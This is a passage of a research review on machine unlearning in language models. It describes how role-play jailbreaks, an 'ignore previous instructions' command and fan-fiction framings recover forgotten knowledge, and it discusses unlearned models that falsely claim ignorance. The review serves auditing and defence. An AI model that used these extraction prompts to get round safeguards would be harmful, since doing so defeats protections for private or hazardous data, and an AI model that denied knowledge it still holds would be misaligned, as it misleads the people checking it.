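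*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that the reference is a poor ideal, because a model can infer or reproduce private or copyrighted material it never saw. The objection is sound for a company that wants to prevent harmful output, whatever its source. An auditor who wants to know whether the model kept something from the forget set still needs the reference to show how much a model can infer without that data.

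### Asking many times

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when a user simply repeats the question. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, their measure is the expected score of the best of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right]$$

If a model gives the right answer 2 percent of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 128 attempts is $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92 percent. To estimate the measure, the researchers drew $n=200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one is

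$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The TOFU test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the stored answer. These results come from sampling from the models' full vocabulary at the ordinary temperature of 1. The last column is calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers | 128 answers, compared with never-trained |
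|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Never-trained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| RULE, with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The rows for gradient difference and NPO support this conclusion. But the never-trained model also reached 0.622, so most of the apparent leakage after 128 attempts can occur without knowledge of the authors. Two newer methods, LoUK and BLUR-NPO, leaked no more than that model on average, although a few facts could still have survived.

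One of the paper's examples, from MUSE, shows how this happens. The question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The never-trained model's most probable answer was a jumble of codes, but the best of its 64 sampled answers was the correct number, 669. A nearby number is an obvious guess for a renumbered bus.

RULE, the researchers' own method, raises the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains the model against those that leak. The resulting model scores far below one that never saw the data, so it avoids correct answers that such a model would sometimes guess. That may suit a company that wants to keep the answers from appearing, but it doesn't meet the standard for exact unlearning. The unusual lack of correct answers could itself be a trace of the forget set.

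The results also depend on the temperature and top-p settings, which control how freely the model samples. Top-p limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable words whose total probability reaches $p$. On TOFU, repeated sampling hardly increased leakage when $p$ was 0.2, even at a high temperature, because the model kept giving much the same answer.

Testing several role-play prompts and counting a question as recovered if any of them works gives the model several attempts, which can raise the score by itself. With the prompt unchanged, drawing four answers instead of one raised the NPO model's score from 0.206 to 0.386 and the never-trained model's score from 0.169 to 0.308. A fair comparison gives the plain question as many attempts as the role-play prompts, with the same sampling settings. By that standard, AOA added little on WHP.

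### A placebo for "I don't know"

Controls are just as necessary when a model says it doesn't know. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions to see whether the unlearned models were honest about what they had forgotten. They count a model as dishonest if it confidently reconstructs forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute, or says it doesn't know and then abandons that position when asked again.

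Researchers added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions, and an NPO model chose it 71.01 percent of the time. When they replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose it 71.12 percent of the time. The original model chose "I don't know" for 12.14 percent of the questions and the weather sentence for 2.36 percent, so its choice depended on what the option meant. (The paper calls this model Qwen3-8B in the text but LLaMA-3-8B in the table.) When they shuffled the options in a test on Zephyr-7B, an NPO model chose the two sentences 19.24 and 17.65 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from chance, which showed that NPO had taught the models to avoid the first four positions.

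The weather sentence is a placebo that keeps the option's position and format but removes the meaning that is supposed to matter. A harmless role serves the same purpose in a role-play audit, because it keeps the character and the extra text but removes the demand to obey.

Refusal-based unlearning failed in a different way. After training with IDK-AP, the model of disputed identity refused 15.01 percent of open questions, up from 5.92 percent, but its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.70 percent, compared with 71.09 before. It had learned to deny knowledge that it still had. (In the BlueDot project, an IDK-AP model had fallen to 35 percent, so the effect evidently varies a lot with the training.)

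Gu and colleagues also asked models that had refused whether they were really sure they didn't know, and allowed only yes or no. A Zephyr model that had undergone RMU and then refusal training declined 63.41 percent of questions at first, but maintained its position on both turns for only 26.17 percent. The researchers call this refusal a brittle façade. Answering "no" shows that the refusal is unstable, but it doesn't show that the model knows any biology. Similarly, removing refusals with an obedient-agent prefix doesn't show that the model has kept the knowledge until someone checks whether its answers are right.

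Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, trains an RMU model to say "I don't know" more consistently, and the trained model refused on both turns for 45.42 percent of the questions. This is more honest only if RMU erased the knowledge. Otherwise "I don't know" is false, and ReVa has only made the model say it more consistently. Brief retraining had brought most of the knowledge back in other RMU models, but Gu and colleagues did not try retraining theirs.

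### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has the original model, the unlearned model and a never-trained reference. The auditor gives each of them the same questions with four prompts:

- the plain question;
- the question after a paragraph of irrelevant text, as long as the obedient-agent prefix;
- the question after a harmless role of the same length, such as a lighthouse keeper;
- the question after the obedient-agent prefix.

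All the prompts ask for a short answer, and the judge doesn't know which model or prompt produced it. The numbers below are invented. They are the shares of questions the models would answer correctly if there were unlimited questions, and they include two possible outcomes for the unlearned model.

| Model | Plain | Irrelevant text | Harmless role | Obedient role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
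| Unlearned, outcome A | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Unlearned, outcome B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Never-trained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Let $G$ be the gain over the plain question, for the unlearned model $u$ or the never-trained model $n$. The effect of obedience, corrected for the effect of having any role and for guessing, is

$$D=\left[G_u(\text{obedient})-G_u(\text{harmless})\right]-\left[G_n(\text{obedient})-G_n(\text{harmless})\right].$$

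In outcome A, the gain is 0.50 with the obedient role and 0.06 with the harmless role, a difference of 0.44. In the never-trained model, the gains are 0.06 and 0.02, a difference of 0.04, so $D=0.40$. Something about the demand to obey brought the answers back, as we would expect if the model had been refusing. A count of refusals should confirm this.

In outcome B, the gains are 0.22 and 0.18. Their difference is 0.04, the same as in the never-trained model, so $D=0$ and obedience contributed nothing. The irrelevant paragraph raised the score by 0.16 but did not help the never-trained model. This fits the other explanation, that unlearning had tied the wrong answers to plain questions and any unfamiliar prompt partly breaks that link.

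$D$ measures why the prompt worked, so $D=0$ does not show that the model in outcome B had forgotten. Comparing the unlearned and never-trained models under the same prompt tests whether knowledge remains. With the obedient role, the model in outcome B scores 0.52 against the never-trained model's 0.16, and even with plain questions it scores 0.30 against 0.10.

The subtraction can also give a false positive when the unlearned model refuses. A model that has lost all the knowledge and says "I don't know" to nearly every question might score 0.02 with the plain question, 0.03 with the harmless role and 0.15 with the obedient one, because it has started to guess. Its $D$ would be $0.12-0.04=0.08$, all of it from guessing. The never-trained model guesses even with the plain question, so its gain of 0.04 is too small to cancel this one. Comparing the scores directly avoids the error, since 0.15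 is no better than the never-trained model's 0.16. A more careful auditor would also give the never-trained model the same refusal training and subtract that version's gain.

Testing the original model with the same prompts measures how much the prompts themselves lower the score. Here the obedient role lowers it by only 0.02. If the score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50, the prefix would be interfering with answers the original model can otherwise give, and a low score from the unlearned model would be weak evidence of forgetting.

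### How many questions it takes

With $N$ questions, a share $S$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$. $D$ combines four such shares, because the plain scores cancel. If the four were independent, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.26\times0.74+0.16\times0.84+0.12\times0.88}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{N}}$$

in outcome A. Using the same questions for every prompt helps. In the best case, a model answers every question with the obedient role that it answered with the harmless one, and the 0.64 falls to 0.28. The table gives the resulting 95 percent margins, which are rough for the smallest test.

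| Questions | Margin if independent | Margin in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±0.39 | ±0.26 |
| 35 | ±0.27 | ±0.18 |
| 400 | ±0.08 | ±0.05 |

Sixteen questions are barely enough to distinguish outcome A's very large effect from zero, and far too few to detect an effect of 0.10. A margin of ±0.10 would require about 250 questions, or 110 in the best case. Questions about the same author are also not fully independent, so the real margins on TOFU would be wider.

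We can apply the same calculation to Chen and colleagues' results if we treat their ROUGE scores as shares of correct answers. AOA's gain of 0.211 on WHP, from 35 questions, has a margin of about ±0.21 if the two scores are independent and ±0.14 in the best case, so it is probably real but could be quite small. The drop of 0.157 for gradient ascent on 16 TOFU questions has a margin of ±0.18 even in the best case, so it could easily be due to chance.

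### Success and failure are not symmetrical

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a role-play prompt reveals surviving knowledge in half of the models that have any, and that good controls limit false alarms to 5 percent of the models that have none. Before the audit, the auditor thinks the knowledge is as likely to have survived as not. A positive result raises the probability that knowledge remains to $0.50/(0.50+0.05)$, or 91 percent. A negative result lowers it only to $0.50/(0.50+0.95)$, or 34 percent.

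With controls, a successful role-play prompt shows that knowledge remains, but a failed one shows only that this prompt did not recover it. Better controls don't change this, because they reduce false alarms without helping to recover more knowledge. For RMU models, which resisted simple prompts but recovered after brief training, one half is probably far too generous, and a failed role-play audit should barely change anyone's view of whether the knowledge remains.

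More formal audits have the same limit. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, treat an audit as an attempt to falsify a claim. They calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, a measure of how much influence the deleted data still has, using attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data. A large bound refutes the claim that a method works, but a small one is only consistent with it, since a better attack might find more influence. Several common methods, including gradient ascent on the forget set, had large bounds in their tests on images and Shakespeare's text. Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small bounds, but the guarantee, not the audit, is the reason to believe the data is gone.

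A test can also accidentally miss knowledge that a model retains. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes how unlearning can appear successful when a metric tests only text that closely resembles the forget set, even though the model still does well on text with a related meaning but a very different internal representation. By Jiang and colleagues' count, MUSE's 100 questions about news articles cover 0.8 percent of the facts in them, so even a perfect result would leave nearly all of those facts untested.

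The researchers who criticised soft-token attacks suggest that auditing unlearning from a model's behaviour may be impossible, and that people may have to rely on verified records of how the developer trained it. Those records would also need safeguards. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* points out that a developer could produce a complete training history that appears to prove it never used someone's data, even though training on that data would have produced exactly the same steps.

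## Unlearning methods built to withstand role-play prompts

Developers have tried several ways to make unlearning withstand role-play prompts. Some train the model to forget the answer as well as refuse to give it, some attack the model during training, and one group tries to remove the role itself. Others leave the material out of the training data. Many of these methods make the prompts succeed less often, but the tests often can't distinguish a model that has forgotten from one that refuses more consistently.

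### Suppressing an answer and teaching ignorance together

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* proposes Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), which combines suppression-based and refusal-based unlearning. The researchers tested it on models that answer questions about images. They trained each model on photographs and biographies of invented people, then tried to make it forget 5 percent of those people.

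These methods aim for "honest ignorance". The model should stop ranking the right answer above the others, say that it doesn't know, and still answer questions about everyone else. The right answer shouldn't rank last either, because an attacker could then find it by picking the lowest-ranked option.

The first loss suppresses the answer. It is the NPO loss applied only to the tokens that carry the forgotten fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", those are the tokens of "Jasper Norwood", so the training leaves the rest of the sentence alone:

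$$L_{\text{span}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_{t\in S}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y$ is the stored answer, and $S$ is the set of positions that hold the fact.

The second loss teaches the model to say that it doesn't know, and it gets its examples from a kind of role-play. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives an instruction saying that it has no information about this person and doesn't recognise them. The model in training, which doesn't see the instruction, writes its own replies. At every token, the loss pulls its predictions towards the teacher's:

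$$L_{\text{ignorance}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\left(\tilde p_t\,\|\,q_t\right)\right]$$

The average is over forget-set questions and the model's replies to them, $T$ is the number of tokens in a reply, and $q_t$ is the prediction of the model being trained for token $t$. The distribution $\tilde p_t$ is the teacher's prediction after the researchers have set the probability of the forgotten answer's tokens to zero and rescaled the rest. Without this masking, the teacher would tend to continue with "Norwood" after "Jasper" appeared in the reply, regardless of its instruction.

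A third loss preserves the model's knowledge of the other people. It works like the second, but the teacher receives the correct answer and nothing is masked. The three losses have equal weight.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 four-option questions about the forgotten people. In the forced-choice probe, the model must pick a letter. The last column shows what percentage of questions about the other people the model refused.

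| Version | Plain question | Forced choice | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67 | 64.17 | – |
| Original, told to say "I don't know" | 0 | 43.33 | – |
| Original, steered towards refusal | 0 | 45.83 | – |
| FASD | 5.00 | 15.83 | 1.16 |
| FASD without suppression | 42.50 | 50.00 | 0.53 |
| FASD without taught ignorance | 53.33 | 58.33 | 0 |
| FASD without masking | 16.67 | 21.67 | 0.42 |
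| FASD without the third loss | 3.33 | 8.33 | 100 |

The second and third rows are controls in which the model's parameters didn't change, so it lost no knowledge. On plain questions they look like perfect unlearning. The forced-choice probe shows that the knowledge is still there, but the controls scored about 20 points below the original on it, so a moderate fall on such a probe is weak evidence of forgetting. FASD's score fell much further, by 48 points.

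Without the suppression loss, the model still declined open questions well, scoring 4.10 out of 5 for appropriate refusals, but it picked the right letter on half of the forced-choice questions. The researchers rightly conclude that refusal alone can hide knowledge. They also credit suppression with removing the knowledge, but their results fit that less well. Suppression without taught ignorance left the forced-choice score at 58.33, close to the original. Only the two losses together lowered it much, possibly because the masked teacher gives the forgotten answer no probability, so the loss that teaches ignorance also suppresses that answer.

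A score of 15.83 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which could mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer. The researchers checked this by putting each option in each of the four positions. Average accuracy was 27.71 percent, compared with 56.04 percent for the original model. An attacker who always chose the model's second or third preference would have been right 30 percent of the time, which is also consistent with chance. These results are good evidence of real suppression on these questions.

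### What FASD's prompt tests measure

The researchers also tried a jailbreak prompt that describes the model as an AI with vast knowledge and tells it to ignore learned refusals. Accuracy was 2.5 percent (3 of 120 questions), half the score on plain questions. They count this as resistance, but a model that had forgotten everything and obeyed the prompt would guess, and would be right about a quarter of the time. The much lower score suggests that the model mostly kept refusing. The test therefore shows that the refusals withstand this prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether the model still has the knowledge.

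Another test supplies the start of the model's reply, but the paper contradicts itself about what that opening contains. According to the main text, it includes the forgotten answer, while according to the appendix, it is a neutral phrase such as "The correct answer is:" with no personal information. The appendix is probably right, since it gives the exact wording. If so, the score of 1.67 percent is weaker evidence than the main text suggests.

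FASD's least favourable result came on the benchmark's second set of questions about the forgotten people, which uses new wording and altered photographs. Multiple-choice accuracy on these questions was 40.0 percent, down from 60.83 before unlearning. The ROUGE score on open questions fell only from 0.354 to 0.329, compared with a fall from 0.613 to 0.080 with the original photographs. Rewording alone does not explain this, because accuracy on paraphrased questions was only 3.89 percent. Much of the forgetting seems to depend on the particular pictures used in training, so a new photograph may be a better attack on this model than any role-play prompt.

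### Training against attacks

Another response is to attack the model during unlearning. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, first built an attack on Llama-3-8B models that had each unlearned a famous person through NPO. The attack searches for the string of tokens that, when added after the question, makes the forgotten answer most probable.

They report that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2 percent of questions, though their introduction says 54 percent. The 55.2 is probably the average ROUGE score under attack rather than a share of questions, because their chart shows average ROUGE scores. The models would probably have scored most of that without the attack, since the largest gain from the attack was 15.25 points and NPO models elsewhere in the paper score about 40 with no attack.

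A string optimised on the original model worked nearly as well as one optimised on the unlearned model, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the unlearned model. Strings optimised without the test questions or the forgotten person's name were weaker, but they still worked better than a fixed set of adversarial questions from GPT-4. Withholding this information also reduces the risk that the string itself contains the answers.

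The remedy is latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations because searching through possible prompts would be slow. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the forgotten answer, which is low when the answer is probable, and let $\delta$ be a vector added to the activations at an early layer:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\ell(\theta;x,\delta,y)\right]$$

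The inner step finds the small perturbation, no longer than $\kappa$, that most increases the answer's probability. The outer step changes the model's parameters so that the answer stays improbable despite this perturbation.

Adding this to NPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score on forgotten material from 40.3 to 15.5. Its score on RWKU's adversarial questions, some of which assign mild roles, fell from 35.3 to 12.0. The optimised strings still worked on models trained this way, but they raised the scores of ordinary NPO models nearly twice as much. Yuan and colleagues did not test an obedient-agent prefix.

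In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) train models against actual jailbreak prompts. They keep a collection of prompts, pick out those that the current model fails to refuse, create variations of them and train the model to refuse these. The success rate of a mixture of six jailbreak methods fell from 21.15 to 4.44 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 16.43 to 12.20 percent on Llama-3-8B. On one set of harmful requests, the AIM role-play prompt's success rate against the Llama-2 model was already only 3.27 percent before training, and it fell to zero. Although Wang and colleagues call the method unlearning, they train refusals and measure compliance, so their results don't show whether the model lost any knowledge.

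*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) leaves jailbreaks out of its tests on the grounds that they target refusal training, which its method doesn't use. But role-play can do more than remove refusals. AOA recovered about half of the loss in WHP, which nobody had trained to refuse, so suppression-based methods should be tested with role-play prompts too.

The RepSelect paper includes a harder test, in which an attacker retrains the model on similar material. It argues that most unlearning changes directions that forgotten and ordinary text share, and that retraining restores them first. RepSelect dampens these shared directions in every update, so it mainly changes directions specific to the forget set. After the retraining attack, the probability of the forgotten answers was still well below its original level, and the reduction was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five common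 methods. If this result holds up elsewhere, it is better evidence of lost knowledge than resistance to any prompt would be.

### Educational and fan-fiction framings

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) also uses a role-playing model as the teacher. One copy of a model is told that it is an assistant that has unlearned the Harry Potter books. A second copy, without that instruction, is trained to match the first copy's scores for the 1,000 tokens the first copy rates most likely to begin the reply.

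The role instruction alone is easy to override, but its effect is much harder to cancel once it is trained into the model's parameters. The instruction lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ROUGE score on 500 Harry Potter questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but telling the model to ignore previous instructions brought the score back to 37.62. The trained DUET model scored 5.98, and the same command raised that only to 7.27.

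Less direct prompts still got the models to reveal answers. Zhong and colleagues rewrote 100 questions as requests for educational purposes or for help with fan fiction, gave each to the models ten times, and had a language model judge whether the replies revealed the answer.

| Method | Educational framing | Fan-fiction framing |
|---|---|---|
| DUET | 36.18% | 35.05% |
| FLAT | 30.79% | 44.26% |
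| Gradient ascent | 34.26% | 45.25% |
| SimNPO | 38.02% | 49.80% |

FLAT trains the model towards a stock refusal and away from the real answer. It leaked less than DUET under the educational framing, and DUET's overall lead comes from the fan fiction framing. The table has no row for the original model or for one that was never trained on the books, so it is unclear how many of these leaks came from hints in the rewritten questions.

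DUET may be vulnerable because it trains only the first token of the reply. Qi and colleagues had found that safety training fails similarly when it changes little beyond the opening words. A request for fan fiction calls for a different opening from DUET's training questions. Zhong's group tried training on more tokens, but this hardly improved forgetting on plain questions and reduced general knowledge. They didn't report results for those versions on the two framings, where training on more tokens would be most likely to help.

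### Removing the role itself

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model unable to play a given character. The model may still be able to describe the character, but it should no longer act like the character when asked.

For a persona $p$, let $C(p)$ be the set of system prompts that request it and $X(p)$ the set of questions that give it a chance to appear. A score $s_p(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly reply $y$ shows the persona. The persona is $\varepsilon$-inaccessible if

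$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)}\left[s_p(x,y)\right]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }c\in C(p)\text{ and }x\in X(p).$$

Unlearning succeeds if the persona was accessible before and no prompt can elicit it afterwards. A test can't try every prompt, so it can show that unlearning failed but can't fully confirm that it succeeded.

PACE computes a persona vector from pairs of replies to the same question, one in an unwanted persona, such as sycophantic, and one in a desirable counterpart, such as honest. Training then aims to change the model's activations just before it replies to a prompt requesting the unwanted persona, so that they lie no further along this vector than the counterpart's activations and otherwise point in the same direction.

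The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 (the persona dominates every reply) to 100 (it never appears). For the last column, which used a smaller set of questions, another language model rewrote the prompt five times based on the replies, and only the reply that showed the persona most strongly counted.

| Persona | Original | NPO | PACE | PACE, worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
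| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 8.8 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 49.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

In the main comparison, PACE suppressed the persona more than any other method in all 12 combinations of three models and four personas. An evil persona scored 91.5 on Llama under the repeated attack. The scores for sycophancy on the other two models were lower, at 79.6 and 77.9.

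None of the five personas is an obedient agent. The closest is probably sycophancy, which was one of the two that came back most under attack. Obedience would be harder to remove safely, since an assistant has to follow instructions. Removing it would make an AOA audit recover less, even if the model still held every fact it was meant to forget. That might protect a deployed service from a common kind of jailbreak, but it would also make a role-play audit's failure to recover those facts even weaker evidence of forgetting.

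### Do preference-based methods resist better?

Chen and colleagues claim that preference-based methods resist extraction better than refusal-based ones. The best evidence for this is that AOA succeeded against rejection tuning but not DPO on Llama-3. Rybak and colleagues' automated search gave mixed results, breaking rejection tuning more often than NPO on WMDP but less often on TOFU.

The test format may explain much of this. Refusals do not protect a model on WMDP's forced-choice questions. TOFU allows free text, and a model that refuses does better against a search with thousands of attempts than one that keeps guessing. DUET's results fit this pattern. It was trained on refusals and leaked less in free text than SimNPO, at 35.6 percent overall compared with 43.9.

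Refusal-based methods also differ greatly in strength. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary refusal training lowered the Harry Potter score only from 39.99 to 37.75, while DUET lowered it to 5.98. DUET also lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 29.4 percent. But DUET changes the scores of possible first tokens, and multiple-choice tests usually read the answer from the first token, so this drop may partly reflect a change in how the model ranks the answer letters.

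The categories also overlap, because some versions of DPO reward refusals. The FASD results suggest the choice between them may matter less than it seems, since neither suppression nor taught ignorance achieved much without the other. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking. An auditor learns more from a forced-choice score and a count of refusals than from the method's name.

### Lost ability and needless refusals

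The table shows how some of these methods affect the material a model should keep and its general knowledge, with scores before and after unlearning. For FASD, the material to keep is tested with questions about other invented people, and general knowledge with questions about real celebrities. The tests for Yuan and colleagues' models use facts related to the forgotten person and trivia, and those for DUET use unrelated questions and MMLU. Scores are comparable only within a row.

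| Method and model | Material to keep | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| FASD, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 → 62.3 | 80.6 → 78.2 |
| NPO, Llama-3-8B | 87.6 → 75.1 | 53.7 → 56.7 |
| NPO with latent attacks, Llama-3-8B | 87.6 → 63.3 | 53.7 → 56.8 |
| Gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 → 41.4 | 61.2 → 48.7 |
| Gradient ascent with latent attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 → 24.3 | 61.2 → 28.8 |
| DUET, Llama-3.2-3B | 84.3 → 78.3 | 61.5 → 61.5 |

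Latent adversarial training doubled the damage NPO did to related facts. Yuan and colleagues say the training has almost no effect on general abilities, which is true of the NPO models but not of gradient ascent on Llama-3.1. PACE lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average on four general tests from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 65.8, depending on the persona.

Needless refusals are rare when the training includes enough questions that the model should still answer. A model trained with FASD refused about 1 percent of questions about the other invented people, but one trained without the method's third loss refused all of them. When Zhong's group told the teacher in DUET to refuse every question, the trained model's score on unrelated questions fell to 50.5, and it also forgot less about Harry Potter.

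FASD's advantage shrank as the forget set grew. It lowered accuracy on forgotten people by 56.7 points when the forget set contained 5 percent of the people, but by only 38.1 points when it contained 15 percent. A company with a steady flow of deletion requests would need to handle the larger sets.

### Leaving the data out

A role-play prompt cannot bring out knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on hazardous biology. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

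The filtered models scored at chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options, and their general abilities did not decline. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. This result contrasts most clearly with the unlearned models that regained their biology scores after a little training on arithmetic.

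Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of methods resisted both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. A role-play prompt that describes its subject in detail could help a filtered model in the same way, although the knowledge would then come from the prompt.

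In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They removed medical text from the training data and, after every 50 steps of pretraining, took one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text each one-billion-parameter model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, 0.23 million after filtering of individual medical words, and 2.09 million after suppression during pretraining. Even the largest figure is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, so an attacker could still train on that much text. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject it was supposed to keep.

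Filtering has practical limits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of its target documents with 44 percent precision, so more than half of what it removed was harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by removing individual tokens, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that removing a dual-use subject also removes its legitimate uses, and that developers often have little control over web-scale data. Filtering also can't account for later requests. In experiments on image models, *Pristine Models* (2026) found that isolating unwanted concepts during pretraining worked better than removing them later, but its authors still expect unlearning to be necessary for restrictions that arise after training.

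O'Brien's group did not test role-play, and their models had no chat training, so an obedient-agent prefix would have had few trained refusals to override. But they released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture. For hazardous biology, the filtered models give auditors something close to a model that never saw the material, which they lack for most facts learned in pretraining. If someone gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same chat training and applied unlearning to the unfiltered one, a role-play audit could compare the two.
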